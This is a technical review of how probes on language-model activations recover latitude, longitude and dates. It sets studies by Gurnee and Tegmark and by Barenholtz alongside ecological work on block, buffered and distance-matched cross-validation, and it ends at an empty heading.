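Barenholtz measured ordering within groups directly by subtracting the group means from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating what remained. A probe that uses only the group labels scores 0. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude within countries, and 0.12 for year of death within centuries. The corresponding scores for Pythia-2.8B were 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10. Within continents, Llama-2-7B scored much higher, at 0.80 for latitude and 0.50 for longitude, but the country oracle scored 0.92 and 0.82.

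Low correlations within groups do not by themselves favour labels over a map. On a blurred but genuine map, errors would also scramble the order of places that lie close together. Suppose the activations contain one continuous coordinate plus random errors that have nothing to do with borders. A least-squares probe with a given R² would then have a within-group correlation of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2(1 - \eta^2)}{R^2(1 - \eta^2) + 1 - R^2}}$$

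The term 1 − η² is the share of the variance within groups. The table compares this value with Barenholtz's measurements.

| Model and target | R² | Variance within groups | Expected *r* for a blurred map or timeline | Measured *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude | 0.88 | 4% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude | 0.88 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.4% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
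| Pythia-2.8B, latitude | 0.76 | 4% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-2.8B, longitude | 0.79 | 3% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.4% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For year of death, the measured correlations match those a blurred timeline would produce, so the poor ordering within centuries is not evidence that the models store century labels instead. For places, all four correlations are lower than a blurred map would produce, which fits the idea that the probes get much of their accuracy from country membership. This calculation is rough, because real errors are probably not independent of borders.

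Language models' answers show a similar drop in accuracy below the country level. *GPSBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle GPS coordinates, found that models identified the correct country 59–97% of the time, the province or state 26–73% of the time and the exact city only 1–23% of the time. The best model for cities, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the country right 96.8% of the time and the city 23.0% of the time. When models named the wrong city, it was in the right country 80% of the time. A model that knew locations only approximately would also produce this pattern, since naming the exact city requires far more precision than naming the country. The province scores suggest that the stronger models, at least, know more than the country.

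### Removing the country from the activations

Barenholtz then tried to remove group membership from the activations themselves. A ridge regression predicted each activation from the item's country or century alone, which is much like averaging the activations of all training items in that group. Barenholtz subtracted this prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations for places, and less than 4% for figures. The new probe's R² was 0.01 or less for every target in both models.

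R² would have fallen to near 0 even if the model had a perfect map, so the fall is not evidence that the model has only a set of country labels. If one direction in the activations tracked latitude exactly, subtracting each country's average activation would also subtract its average latitude, leaving only how far north or south a place lies within its country. Those differences make up 4% of the variance in latitude, so even a perfect probe could not score above 0.04.

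The correlation within countries can help distinguish a model that has only country features from one that has a map. After the subtraction, it would be 0 for the first model and 1 for the second if its map were perfect.

| Model | Latitude, before | Latitude, after | Longitude, before | Longitude, after | Year of death, before | Year of death, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
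| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

For places, the correlations rose considerably. A probe on the full activations is fitted to minimize total squared error, and nearly all the variance lies between countries. Once the country information is removed, the new probe can only use differences between places in the same country, and it picks up information the first probe largely missed. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variance in latitude within countries. This is consistent with the tiny R², because 30% of 4% is about 0.01.

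This result counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the model's activations encode only a place's country. Llama-2-7B's activations also contain substantial information about where a place lies within its country. For historical figures, the correlations barely changed, so the test gives little additional evidence of fine ordering in time.

The support for a map is only partial because a probe can also turn state or province labels into coordinates. If the activations contain a feature for each state or province, a probe can give each feature a weight that reflects the region's position within the country. Gurnee and Tegmark report that about 25% of their world places had a state or province in the name, and that they rearranged these names into forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg lists such modifiers among the clues that a predictor could learn from spelling alone.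 A feature doesn't have to follow official boundaries. For example, one that was high across all of southern Italy would help a probe order Italian towns from north to south, but it wouldn't help with towns in France.

Barenholtz's correlation also gives more weight to countries whose places are widely spread, because those places lie furthest from the country's mean. State features in a few very large countries could therefore raise the overall figure considerably. Some of the ordering also overlaps with static embeddings. When Barenholtz removed the part of the remaining activations that static embeddings could predict, the correlations for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude.

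Barenholtz kept Gurnee and Tegmark's original split, so the new probe was trained on places from almost every country in which it was tested. It could therefore learn separate weights for Iowa, Bavaria and Calabria. A stricter version would train the probe on the remainders from some countries and test how well it orders places in others. Weights for individual states wouldn't help there, but a direction that means "further north" in every country would still put the places in the right order.

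## Block and buffered cross-validation in ecology

Ecologists had to deal with test sites that lie close to training sites before researchers began looking for maps in language models. They measure something, such as the mass of wood in a forest, at a limited number of sites. They then train a model to predict it from climate data and satellite images, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. If they choose the test sites at random, many will have a training site nearby, just as many test names have a training name nearby in a random split of a probing dataset.

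Ecologists commonly use two remedies for autocorrelation, block and buffered cross-validation. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) review both in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* and recommend blocking wherever the data have a dependence structure. Some statisticians reject both methods for evaluating maps.

### The two procedures

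Block cross-validation, also known as spatial K-fold cross-validation, holds out whole areas at a time:

1. Divide the study area into blocks. These can be grid squares, clusters of nearby sites or natural units such as river catchments.
2. Assign the blocks to K folds, so that all the sites in a block are in the same fold.
3. Hold out one fold, train the model on the others and predict the values at the held-out sites.
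4. Repeat this for every fold and compute the score from all the predictions together.

Buffered cross-validation usually tests one site at a time. For a test site *i* and a radius *r*, the training set contains only the sites further away than *r*:

$$T_i(r) = \{\, j : d(i,j) > r \,\}$$

1. Choose a test site and a series of radii that starts at zero.
2. For each radius, remove every site within that distance from the training data, train the model on the rest and predict the value at the test site.
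3. Repeat this for many test sites.
4. Compute a separate score for each radius and plot the scores against the radius.

With a radius of zero, buffered cross-validation is ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation. Plotting the model's accuracy against the radius shows how quickly it falls as nearby training data are removed. Block cross-validation gives only one score for a whole range of distances, but it requires far fewer training runs. Ten folds require ten runs, whereas buffered cross-validation with 1,000 test sites and 16 radii requires 16,000.

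### How large blocks and buffers should be

Researchers can set the radius of a buffer to the range of the semivariogram, beyond which training sites are of little help. Blocks have to be considerably larger, because sites near the edge of a block still have training sites just across the border. In a square block with side *L* and training data all around it, the share of sites within a distance *r* of the edge is

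$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2r}{L}\right)^2$$

If a block's side is twice the range, every site in the block is within range of the training data. At four times the range, 75% of the sites still are, and at ten times, 36% are. In a simulation by Roberts and colleagues, where the model's errors were correlated over about 10 grid cells, a buffer of that size gave a good estimate of the true error, but blocks had to be substantially larger to do the same. Researchers can also put a buffer around each held-out block.

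Researchers still have to decide which semivariogram to use, because the target, the predictors and the model's errors can all have different ranges. Roberts and colleagues treat the range of the errors as a minimum. A flexible model can fit a spatial pattern using any predictor that happens to vary similarly, which leaves errors that look independent. Roberts and colleagues therefore advise examining the raw data first. Valavi's *Package 'blockCV'* documents software that estimates the range for sample points and for mapped predictors, as an initial distance scale for designing folds.

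The range of autocorrelation can also depend on direction. If a model lacks an important temperature variable, its errors may be correlated over longer distances from north to south than from east to west, so blocks can be narrower from east to west. If autocorrelation extends over more than half the width of the study area, no block size or arrangement will make the test sites independent.

### Tuning within blocks

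Many models have settings that researchers choose by trial, such as the penalty λ in ridge regression. Researchers must not use the held-out block to choose these settings, so they divide the training data again and compare settings on these inner folds. The inner folds should also consist of whole blocks, because random folds favour settings that work well when the training data include neighbours of the points being predicted.

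Roberts and colleagues demonstrated this with 50 simulated species. Body mass was a quadratic function of latitude, plus errors that were similar in closely related species. They used several methods to choose among eight polynomials of increasing complexity. Random folds and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation chose the right one in only 12–18% of 100 runs, and more often chose one that was too complex. Folds made of related species did well, as did buffers that excluded close relatives. A regression that included relatedness in its error term did best, choosing correctly in 60% of runs.

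The same problem could affect probes. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which usually leaves close neighbours of the held-out point in the training data. This probably favours a smaller penalty than would be best for an unseen region. If a probe tuned this way does badly on a held-out continent, part of the error may come from the choice of λ rather than from the activations.

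### Dependence in time, space, groups and descent

Observations can be related in ways other than distance on the ground. Roberts and colleagues distinguish four kinds of dependence and illustrate each with an imaginary study.

| Dependence | Example | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Antelope numbers resemble the previous year's, and so may rainfall | Runs of consecutive years |
| Space | Lizards spread from island to island, and nearby islands have similar climates | Connected areas |
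| Group | Hyenas in a group move together, and each group lives in its own kind of tree cover | Whole groups or individuals |
| Descent | Related trees tolerate drought to a similar degree and may grow at similar distances from the coast | Whole branches of the family tree |

In each example, unmeasured causes vary with the predictor, so the model attributes their effects to the predictor. Even if climate had no effect on the lizards, a model could use it to identify which part of the archipelago an island is in. A random test set can't expose this mistake, because the same correlation holds there.

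A study of 43 female elk in Canada shows how researchers can find out which kind of dependence matters. Roberts and colleagues used positions from satellite collars to model where the elk chose to go. The model seemed outstanding when every elk had positions in both the training and test sets. When the researchers held out whole animals, its score was lower and much more variable. It made no further difference if the home ranges of the held-out animals didn't overlap with those in the training set. The test positions had therefore been easy to predict because they came from the same animals as the training positions, and sharing an area added little.

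### When blocks force extrapolation

Blocks can also make a test too hard. Climate follows geography, so holding out the northern part of a study area may remove all the cold sites from the training data. The model then has to extrapolate to temperatures it has never seen, even if the finished map would never require this. Roberts and colleagues warn that errors from such a test can be too high as an estimate of how well the model interpolates. They match the folds to the structure of the data and to the purpose of the model:

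| Purpose | Independent items | Items with a dependence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting under conditions like those in training | Random folds | Blocks in time, space, group or descent |
| Predicting under new conditions | Folds that separate the conditions | Folds that separate both |

To limit unwanted extrapolation, they suggest making blocks no larger than necessary, keeping as much training data as possible and giving each fold a similar mix of conditions. One way to get a similar mix is to assign blocks to folds in a checkerboard pattern, so that each fold contains blocks from all over the study area. These measures help less for a probe that predicts latitude, because holding out a region can remove a whole range of latitudes from the training data.

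A fall in accuracy at long distances can have other causes. Roberts and colleagues predicted where Douglas firs grow in western North America. The model's errors were almost uncorrelated beyond about 220 km, yet accuracy kept falling in tests with gaps of up to 1,500 km. Separating sites by climate had only a moderate effect, so extrapolation was unlikely to explain the decline. The team thinks it more likely that the relationship between trees and climate varies by region, for example because competitors, diseases and local adaptations differ.

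### Forest biomass in central Africa

Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind both had good test scores. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that random test sets had inflated the scores. The data behind the maps were not public, so they repeated the general method with their own.

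Forestry companies had recorded 11.8 million trees on about 190,000 plots in five countries. Ploton's team grouped these plots into 59,857 square pixels 1 km wide and kept the 28,225 that had stable forest cover and enough plots. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil. In the semivariogram, biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, and the predictors over roughly 250 to 500 km.

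The team tested the model with ten random folds and then with 44 clusters of pixels, each at most 150 km across. They also ran a buffered test on 1,000 pixels.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Buffer of 0 km | 0.50 | about the same as with random folds |
| Buffer of about 50 km | about 0.15 | higher |
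| Buffer of more than 100 km | about 0 | about the same as guessing the mean |
| Always guessing the training mean | – | 82.0 |

Here R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, which can't be negative and ignores systematic errors. The conclusion is the same if R² is instead calculated by comparing the typical prediction error with the error of guessing the mean, which gives 0.52 for random folds and 0.11 for spatial folds.

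Extrapolation probably does not explain much of the fall in the buffered test. Before testing a pixel, the team removed all training pixels within the largest radius and checked that the remaining ones still covered its climate and satellite values. If they didn't, the team chose another pixel. This check rules out individual values beyond the range of the training data, although unfamiliar combinations could still occur.

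The team then trained a second random forest on longitude and latitude alone. Its R² and typical error were very similar to those of the full model and changed in the same way as the buffer grew. They also used the 36 variables to predict each pixel's coordinates, with a typical error of about 25 km from only 500 training pixels. The climate, terrain and satellite values therefore showed roughly where a pixel was, and the model could predict its biomass from nearby training pixels. The coordinates-only comparison is no use for a probe that predicts location, because the coordinates are what the probe has to predict.

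Checking the model's errors for spatial autocorrelation, a common diagnostic, did not reveal the problem. The errors from the test with random folds showed no autocorrelation because the random forest's predictions had captured the spatial pattern. Anyone who used those errors to choose a block size would have concluded that no blocks were necessary.

Ploton and colleagues also re-examined a world map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. The original model used 73 predictors and had an R² of 0.86 with random folds, while a model with only coordinates reached 0.80. This doesn't mean that the nematode map or the carbon maps are wrong. The team argues that the carbon maps would be no better than interpolation between measured sites and can't show what determines biomass elsewhere. The team acknowledges that other uses of the satellite data, such as tracking changes within the year, might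 predict biomass better.

### Paintings as predictors

If any smoothly varying predictors can identify a location, they don't need to have anything to do with nature. *Paintings predict the distribution of species* tested this on 509 European species by comparing models based on real climate and terrain data with models based on pseudo-predictors derived from paintings. Most of the painting models scored as good on the usual measures of how well a model separates places where a species lives from other places, and some scored higher than the models with real data.

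Paintings can predict where a species lives because they contain large patches of similar colour and species often live in connected areas. Colours from several paintings can together identify a location, much as the random curves along the road did, and a flexible model can learn which colour combinations occur within a species' range.

On average, tests in distant areas exposed the painting models better than tests without this separation. The paper therefore recommends judging models only by how well they transfer to such areas, but warns that even these scores require great caution.

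### The case for probability sampling

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that ecologists who use blocks and buffers have misunderstood what they need to measure. A finished map covers a fixed set of *N* places, and its accuracy is the average error over all of them:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{z}_i - z_i)^2}$$

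Here *z* is the true value at a place and *ẑ* is the value on the map. Researchers can't visit every place, but they can draw a probability sample, in which every place has a nonzero chance of selection and they know that chance for the places they select. In the simplest design, all places have the same chance, and the average squared error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole map.

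This remains true however strongly the values are autocorrelated. On average, a random sample includes places near to and far from the training sites in the same proportions as the map. Random selection also makes the test sites independent, so researchers don't need to keep them apart. Spatial cross-validation leaves out places near the training sites, so it tests only the harder parts of the map. Wadoux and colleagues conclude that it has "no theoretical underpinning" as a measure of map accuracy.

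To test this, they treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 training samples of 500 pixels for each of three designs: a regular grid with a random starting point, a simple random sample and a clustered sample. For every sample, they trained a random forest on 28 variables and computed its true error over the whole rectangle. They then compared four ways of estimating that error.

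| Method | Grid or random sample | Clustered sample |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probability sample | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random folds | Nearly unbiased | Error too low |
| Spatial folds | Error too high | Error too high |
| Buffered leave-one-out | Error far too high | Error far too high |

The distances explain much of this result. With 500 random sites in a rectangle of this size, a typical place is about 28 km from the nearest site. Wadoux's team followed the procedure of Ploton and colleagues and used a 350 km buffer, slightly more than the range of autocorrelation. The buffered test therefore measured errors at distances from the nearest site that almost never occur on the map. The buffer also removed up to a quarter of the training area around each test pixel.

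The Amazon simulation is compatible with the central African study. Its random folds were also too optimistic when samples were clustered, and the central African plots lay in dense clusters within logging concessions, with large unsampled areas between them. The R² of 0.53 is therefore probably too high for the whole central African forest, while 0.14 may be too low for the parts close to the plots.

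Wadoux and colleagues also point out that spatial cross-validation has conflicting aims, and they see no proper solution. Its users want training and test sites to be far enough apart to be independent, but similar enough to avoid extrapolation. But most ecologists work with data that others collected for other purposes, and a new probability sample is often too expensive or impossible to collect.

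### Matching the distances met in use

*Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation* (Milà, Mateu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a compromise for researchers who have no probability sample. The method arranges the test so that the distances between test and training sites resemble those between the places on the map and the training sites, without trying to make the test sites independent.

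The original method trains a model for every site, which takes too long with large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a faster version with K folds. Let *G*<sub>CV</sub>(*r*) be the share of test sites that have a training site within distance *r* during cross-validation, and *G*<sub>map</sub>(*r*) the share of places on the map that have one. The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

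$$W = \int \left| G_{\text{CV}}(r) - G_{\text{map}}(r) \right| dr$$

If both curves come from the same number of distances, *W* is the average absolute difference between the two sorted lists, matched in order. For example, suppose four test sites lie 1, 1, 2 and 2 km from the nearest training site, while four places on the map lie 1, 10, 30 and 60 km away. *W* is (0 + 9 + 28 + 58)/4, or about 24 km. Folds with such short test distances would make the map look more accurate than it is.

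The algorithm looks for the folds with the smallest *W*:

1. Test whether the training sites are closer to each other than the places on the map are to the training sites. If they are not, use random folds.
2. Otherwise, group the training sites into clusters and repeat this with many different numbers of clusters.
3. For each number, merge the clusters into K folds and put neighbouring clusters into different folds where possible.
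4. Calculate *W* for each arrangement and keep the one with the lowest value.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on an artificial species in Spain and Portugal, with 100 training sites in patterns that ranged from regular to strongly clustered. The method's error estimates were reasonably reliable for all the patterns. Random folds worked for random samples but failed for clustered ones, and spatial folds generally overestimated the error. The mismatch *W* explained at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the true error. With 4,000 clustered sites, the K-fold version reduced the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

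The results were weaker for a biomass map of Europe. *W* explained only 28% of the variation, and the estimated error was too low when the sample was strongly clustered. The team suggests that differences in conditions such as climate may matter as well as geographic distance. The method also requires researchers to know in advance which area the model will predict. If this area is far from all the training sites, the sites may be too close together to reproduce those distances. Linnenbrink's team agrees with Wadoux and colleagues that a probability sample is always preferable if researchers can get one.

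Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, extend this idea to the whole dispute. They argue that interpolation and extrapolation are the ends of a continuum, because predicting across a large gap between clusters of training sites can be as difficult as predicting in a new region. They measure where a task lies on this continuum by comparing the distances from each training site to the nearest other training site with the distances from each place on the map to the nearest training site. The larger the difference, the more the task resembles extrapolation.

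They repeated the Amazon simulation and added a moderately clustered sample and a task in a new region. Random folds had distances similar to those on the map only for the random sample. Spatial folds had distances that were too long for every task except the new region. They recommend methods that adapt the test to the area the model will predict, and call this "prediction-domain adaptive evaluation".

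Another such method, by Brenning and Suesse (2026), weights test sites to approximate the conditions in which a model will make predictions. Suppose 80% of test sites are near a training site and have a mean squared error of 100, while the remaining 20% are far from one and have an error of 400. The unweighted average is 160. If 80% of the map is far from any training site, the correct average is 340, which researchers can obtain by giving the distant test sites more weight. This only works if the test set contains some distant sites.

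### Simulations of transfer to a new landscape

Unlike Wadoux's simulations, those in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* target a model's error on new landscapes. Mahoney and colleagues generated 100 artificial landscapes with the same rules, following the design of Roberts and colleagues. They trained a random forest on each landscape and tested it on the other 99, where it had no nearby training points to help it. The average error was 0.715. They then checked how often each cross-validation method, applied to a single landscape, gave an error estimate within the range that contained 90% of the true errors.

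| Method | Mean estimate, all settings | In range, all settings | In range, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of sites | 0.743 | 37% | 60% |
| Discs of sites | 0.641 | 32% | 60% |
| Square blocks | 0.664 | 28% | 61% |
| Random folds | 0.440 | 2% | 2% |
| Buffered leave-one-out | 0.429 | 1% | 7% |
| Training data used for testing | 0.189 | 0% | 0% |

Random folds underestimated the error by more than a third. Holding out a whole group of neighbouring sites with a buffer around it worked best. In these tests, the centre of the held-out group was about 25–41% of the landscape's width from the nearest training data, and the target's autocorrelation range averaged 25% of that width. This supports using the semivariogram to choose distances. Even with the best settings, about 40% of the estimates were outside the range, so a single block score is a fairly rough measure.

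The poor result for buffered leave-one-out is surprising because Roberts and colleagues found that it worked well in similar landscapes. The way the scores were averaged may explain part of the difference. Mahoney's team describes cross-validation as averaging the scores of the test sets. If each test set contains only one site, its root mean squared error is the absolute error, and the average over all sites is the mean absolute error. For normally distributed errors, this is about 80% of the root mean squared error. Correcting for this would raise the estimate with the largest buffer from 0.52 to about 0.66, much closer to the target. *kNNDM CV* recommends pooling all predictions before computing a score, which avoids the problem.

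### What each side estimates

Much of the disagreement disappears if one treats a model's error as a function of distance. Let *e*(*d*) be the mean squared error at places whose nearest training site is *d* away, and *p*(*d*) the share of the map at that distance. The error of the whole map is then

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{map}} = \sum_d p(d)\, e(d)$$

Wadoux and colleagues want to estimate this sum, which a probability sample does directly. If the training sites are clustered, random folds give too much weight to short distances, and distance matching tries to correct this. A buffered test with a growing radius traces the curve *e*(*d*). Mahoney's team wants the value of *e*(*d*) at distances where neighbours no longer help.

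The central African figures show how much the weights matter. The typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare with random folds and about 82 beyond 100 km. If half of a map had the first error and half the second, its typical error would be about 70 and its R² about 0.26. The same model could therefore have an R² of 0.53, 0.26 or 0, depending on where it makes predictions. Distance accounts for much of the difference between the published scores, but not all of it, as the Douglas fir results show.

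For a probe, the list of names corresponds to the map. Wadoux's argument therefore supports using random splits to measure decodability, but the claim of shared coordinates depends on the probe's error at long distances.

Wadoux and colleagues complain that studies of spatial cross-validation don't define what it means to validate a model as opposed to a map. The claim of shared coordinates provides a definition, because if it is true, directions learned in some regions will also work in others. Linnenbrink and colleagues limit their 2026 recommendations to models built for prediction and note that models built for explanation may need different tests. Most probes are built for explanation, because researchers already know the coordinates of the places and train the probe to find out what the language model represents.

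## What happens when regions and periods are held out of language-model probes

Two studies have tested language-model probes on whole regions and periods left out of the probes' training data, and their results look very different. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country or century at a time, and most of their probes still did much better than chance. Barenholtz left out whole continents and periods of 200 years or more, and the probes lost most of their accuracy. Much of the difference comes from the size of the held-out blocks and how each study scores errors. Treating longitude as an ordinary number also causes part of the failure on continents.

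### Holding out one country or century

For each held-out block, Gurnee and Tegmark trained a new probe and measured its proximity error, where 0.5 is chance and lower is better. The table compares this error with the error on test names from the same block under the default split, where the training data include other names from that block. All figures are averages over blocks.

| Dataset | Block | 7B, default split | 7B, held out | 70B, default split | 70B, held out |
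|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | Decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For Llama-2-70B, the error for places around the world more than doubled, while the error for historical figures hardly changed. The error for places in New York City rose to 0.433, not far below chance. Garg notes that this fits a separate finding that the spelling of New York names alone predicts their locations with an R² of 0.33, better than a probe on Llama-2-7B does.

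A larger model helped more with held-out periods than with held-out countries. Between the 7B and 70B models, the error fell from 0.158 to 0.122 for held-out decades of songs, films and books, but only from 0.170 to 0.164 for held-out countries.

### Why one block leaves a small gap

Holding out all Belgian places still leaves French, Dutch and German ones in a probe's training data. This test can expose a probe that relies on a separate membership feature for each country, but not one that interpolates between neighbouring countries. To expose interpolation, researchers would also have to remove neighbouring places from the training data, as a buffer does.

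The gap is even smaller for historical figures. On Llama-2-7B, the median error for year of death is about 100 years under random folds, so holding out a century mostly removes training names whose dates are within the probe's usual error of the test dates. The dataset spans about thirty centuries, and the probe has to predict beyond the dates in its training data only when the earliest or latest century is held out. A probe that can only interpolate would therefore have almost the same average error whether or not each century was held out.

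### What proximity error hides

Proximity error counts how many other names are predicted to be closer to a name's true position than that name is, so it depends on how many names lie nearby as well as on how far off the prediction is. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it because an error of 500 km matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. But the metric also makes large errors look small wherever the data are sparse.

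This effect can be strong for the historical figures. Barenholtz's version of the data has about 35 deaths per year between 1386 and 1599, but only about 3 per year before 1151. If the predictions have roughly the same distribution as the true dates, a 200-year error gives a proximity error of more than a third for someone who died in 1500, but only about 0.04 for someone from the sparse early period. The average over blocks gives a sparse ancient century the same weight as a dense modern one.

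For places, the held-out score may reflect little more than identifying the right continent. Suppose a probe could identify only a place's continent and guessed the position of a random place there. On average, half of the continent's places would be closer to the true location than the guess. Given the number of names from each continent, the proximity error would be at least 0.12. It would be higher for places in countries like Morocco, which is closer to much of Europe than to most of Africa. The score of 0.164 for held-out countries is in the same range.

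### Right direction, wrong position

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the predictions for each held-out country and state landed. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction from the average position of the training places, but in the wrong place. They describe this as correct relative position but incorrect absolute position. They think the probes find features that the model has learned, but memorise how to convert the model's own coordinates into latitude and longitude. They call the pattern weak evidence for this, because features that several countries share could also produce it.

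Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the few directions in which the activations vary most. The probes needed far fewer directions to get the rank order right than to predict the values accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model represents the order explicitly and that the probe needs the extra directions to convert it into coordinates. However, they used the default split for this test, so features for countries and periods could also have supplied the order.

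### Holding out five periods

Barenholtz sorted the historical figures by year of death and divided them into five periods of about 7,000 people each. A ridge probe trained on four periods then predicted the dates of everyone in the fifth, and this was repeated until each period had been held out. Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance at 60% of the model's depth so that the held-out names could not influence the choice. On Llama-2-7B, R² over the pooled predictions was 0.19, compared with 0.78 under random folds. On Pythia-2.8B, it was 0.11, compared with 0.68.

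These pooled scores mix two tasks. The probe has to interpolate for the three middle periods, which have training data on both sides, and extrapolate for the periods before 1151 and after 1814.

The table compares the median errors, in years, with the errors from three constant guesses: the middle of the period, one end of it, and the median date in the training data. The errors for the guesses are estimates that assume dates are spread evenly within each period, which is roughly true after 1150 but not before.

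| Period held out | Width | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | Guessing the middle | Guessing one end | Guessing the training median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC–1150 | 2,085 | 509 | 538 | – | – | – |
| 1151–1385 | 235 | 133 | 191 | 59 | 118 | about 340 |
| 1386–1599 | 214 | 108 | 137 | 54 | 107 | about 120 |
| 1600–1814 | 215 | 97 | 133 | 54 | 108 | about 310 |
| 1815–2021 | 207 | 337 | 328 | 52 | 104 | about 520 |
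| Random folds, all periods | – | 101 | 139 | – | – | – |

In the middle periods, the errors on Llama-2-7B are close to the 101-year error with random folds. For 1151–1385 and 1600–1814, they are also far below the error from guessing the training median, so the probe finds roughly the right part of the timeline. The result for 1386–1599 is less informative because the training median lies just outside that period.

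But the errors are also about as large as they would be if the probe placed everyone at one end of the gap. A probe could do this by mistaking people from the missing period for people from the period before or after. The test can't rule this out, since the probe's normal error is half the width of the gap. A gap several times wider than the normal error would be a better test.

Errors are several times larger at the ends of the timeline. For people who died after 1814, the probe's median error is 337 years, while always guessing 1814 would give a median error of about 104. If most of the probe's predictions are too early, as one would expect, it typically places someone who died around 1918 near 1580, not even at the late end of its training dates. It still does better than guessing the training median.

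If the squared median errors are a rough guide, these two periods account for about nine-tenths of the squared error behind the pooled score. The fall from 0.78 to 0.19 is therefore mostly a failure to extrapolate.

This is evidence against a timeline in which one direction in the activations tracks the year from antiquity to the present and the probe relies on that direction. It is weaker evidence against a curved timeline, such as Modell's curve through the activations for release dates, which could put years in the right order even though a straight line fitted to one part of it would miss the rest.

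Commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, show a similar pattern. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used no trained probe. They took a few early and a few late texts as seeds, subtracted the sum of one group's vectors from the sum of the other's, and ranked other texts by how closely their vectors matched the resulting direction. On newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025, this put days between the seeds in roughly the right order but was unreliable for days before or after them. They conclude that the direction reflects how the news changed over a particular period rather than a general axis of time.

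### Holding out continents

Barenholtz also left out each of five continents in turn and trained one probe on the other four to predict latitude and longitude. On Llama-2-7B, the pooled R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under random folds. On Pythia-2.8B, the scores were −0.31 and −0.74, compared with 0.75 and 0.79. The table gives Llama-2-7B's median errors in degrees.

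| Continent held out | Names | Latitude error | Longitude error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,406 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 9,953 | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 7,104 | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 9,614 | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| Random folds, all continents | 32,603 | 3 | 8 |

Leaving out a continent can remove a whole range of target values from the training data. Almost all the places west of 30° W are in the Americas, so a probe trained without them has to predict longitudes far below nearly all those it was trained on. This can't explain every failure, because the other continents cover all of Africa's latitudes and longitudes, and the errors on Africa when it is held out are still much larger than the overall errors under random folds.

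### What a constant guess would score

A negative R² means the probe predicts worse than always guessing the mean of all places, including the held-out ones. This baseline is unfair because it uses data the probe wasn't trained on. If the Americas are held out, the best constant the probe could learn is the mean of the other continents, which is always further from the Americas than the overall mean is.

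If a continent has a share *s* of the names and its own mean is a distance *D* from the overall mean, its distance from the training mean is

$$D_{\text{train}} = \frac{D}{1 - s}$$

Holding out one of five equally large continents multiplies the squared distance between its mean and the training mean by 1.56. If all the variation lay between continents, guessing the training mean would give a pooled R² of −0.56. For the Americas, which have 31% of the names, the squared distance doubles.

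Typical coordinates for each continent give a rough estimate of how guessing the training mean would score on the actual data. With longitudes of 20° E for Africa, 90° W for the Americas, 90° E for Asia, 10° E for Europe and 140° E for Oceania, and some allowance for the spread within each, the score would be about −0.7. A similar calculation for latitude gives about −0.4. By these estimates, the probe on Llama-2-7B is slightly better than a constant guess for latitude and about equal to one for longitude.

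The errors for single continents fit this estimate. Without the Americas, the mean longitude of the training places would be about 56° E. A probe that always predicted this mean would be off by 151 degrees for a place at 95° W, which is close to the actual probe's median error of 152.5 degrees for the Americas. The probe's predictions seem to have contained almost no information that these places lay west of all the others.

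### How a perfect globe would score

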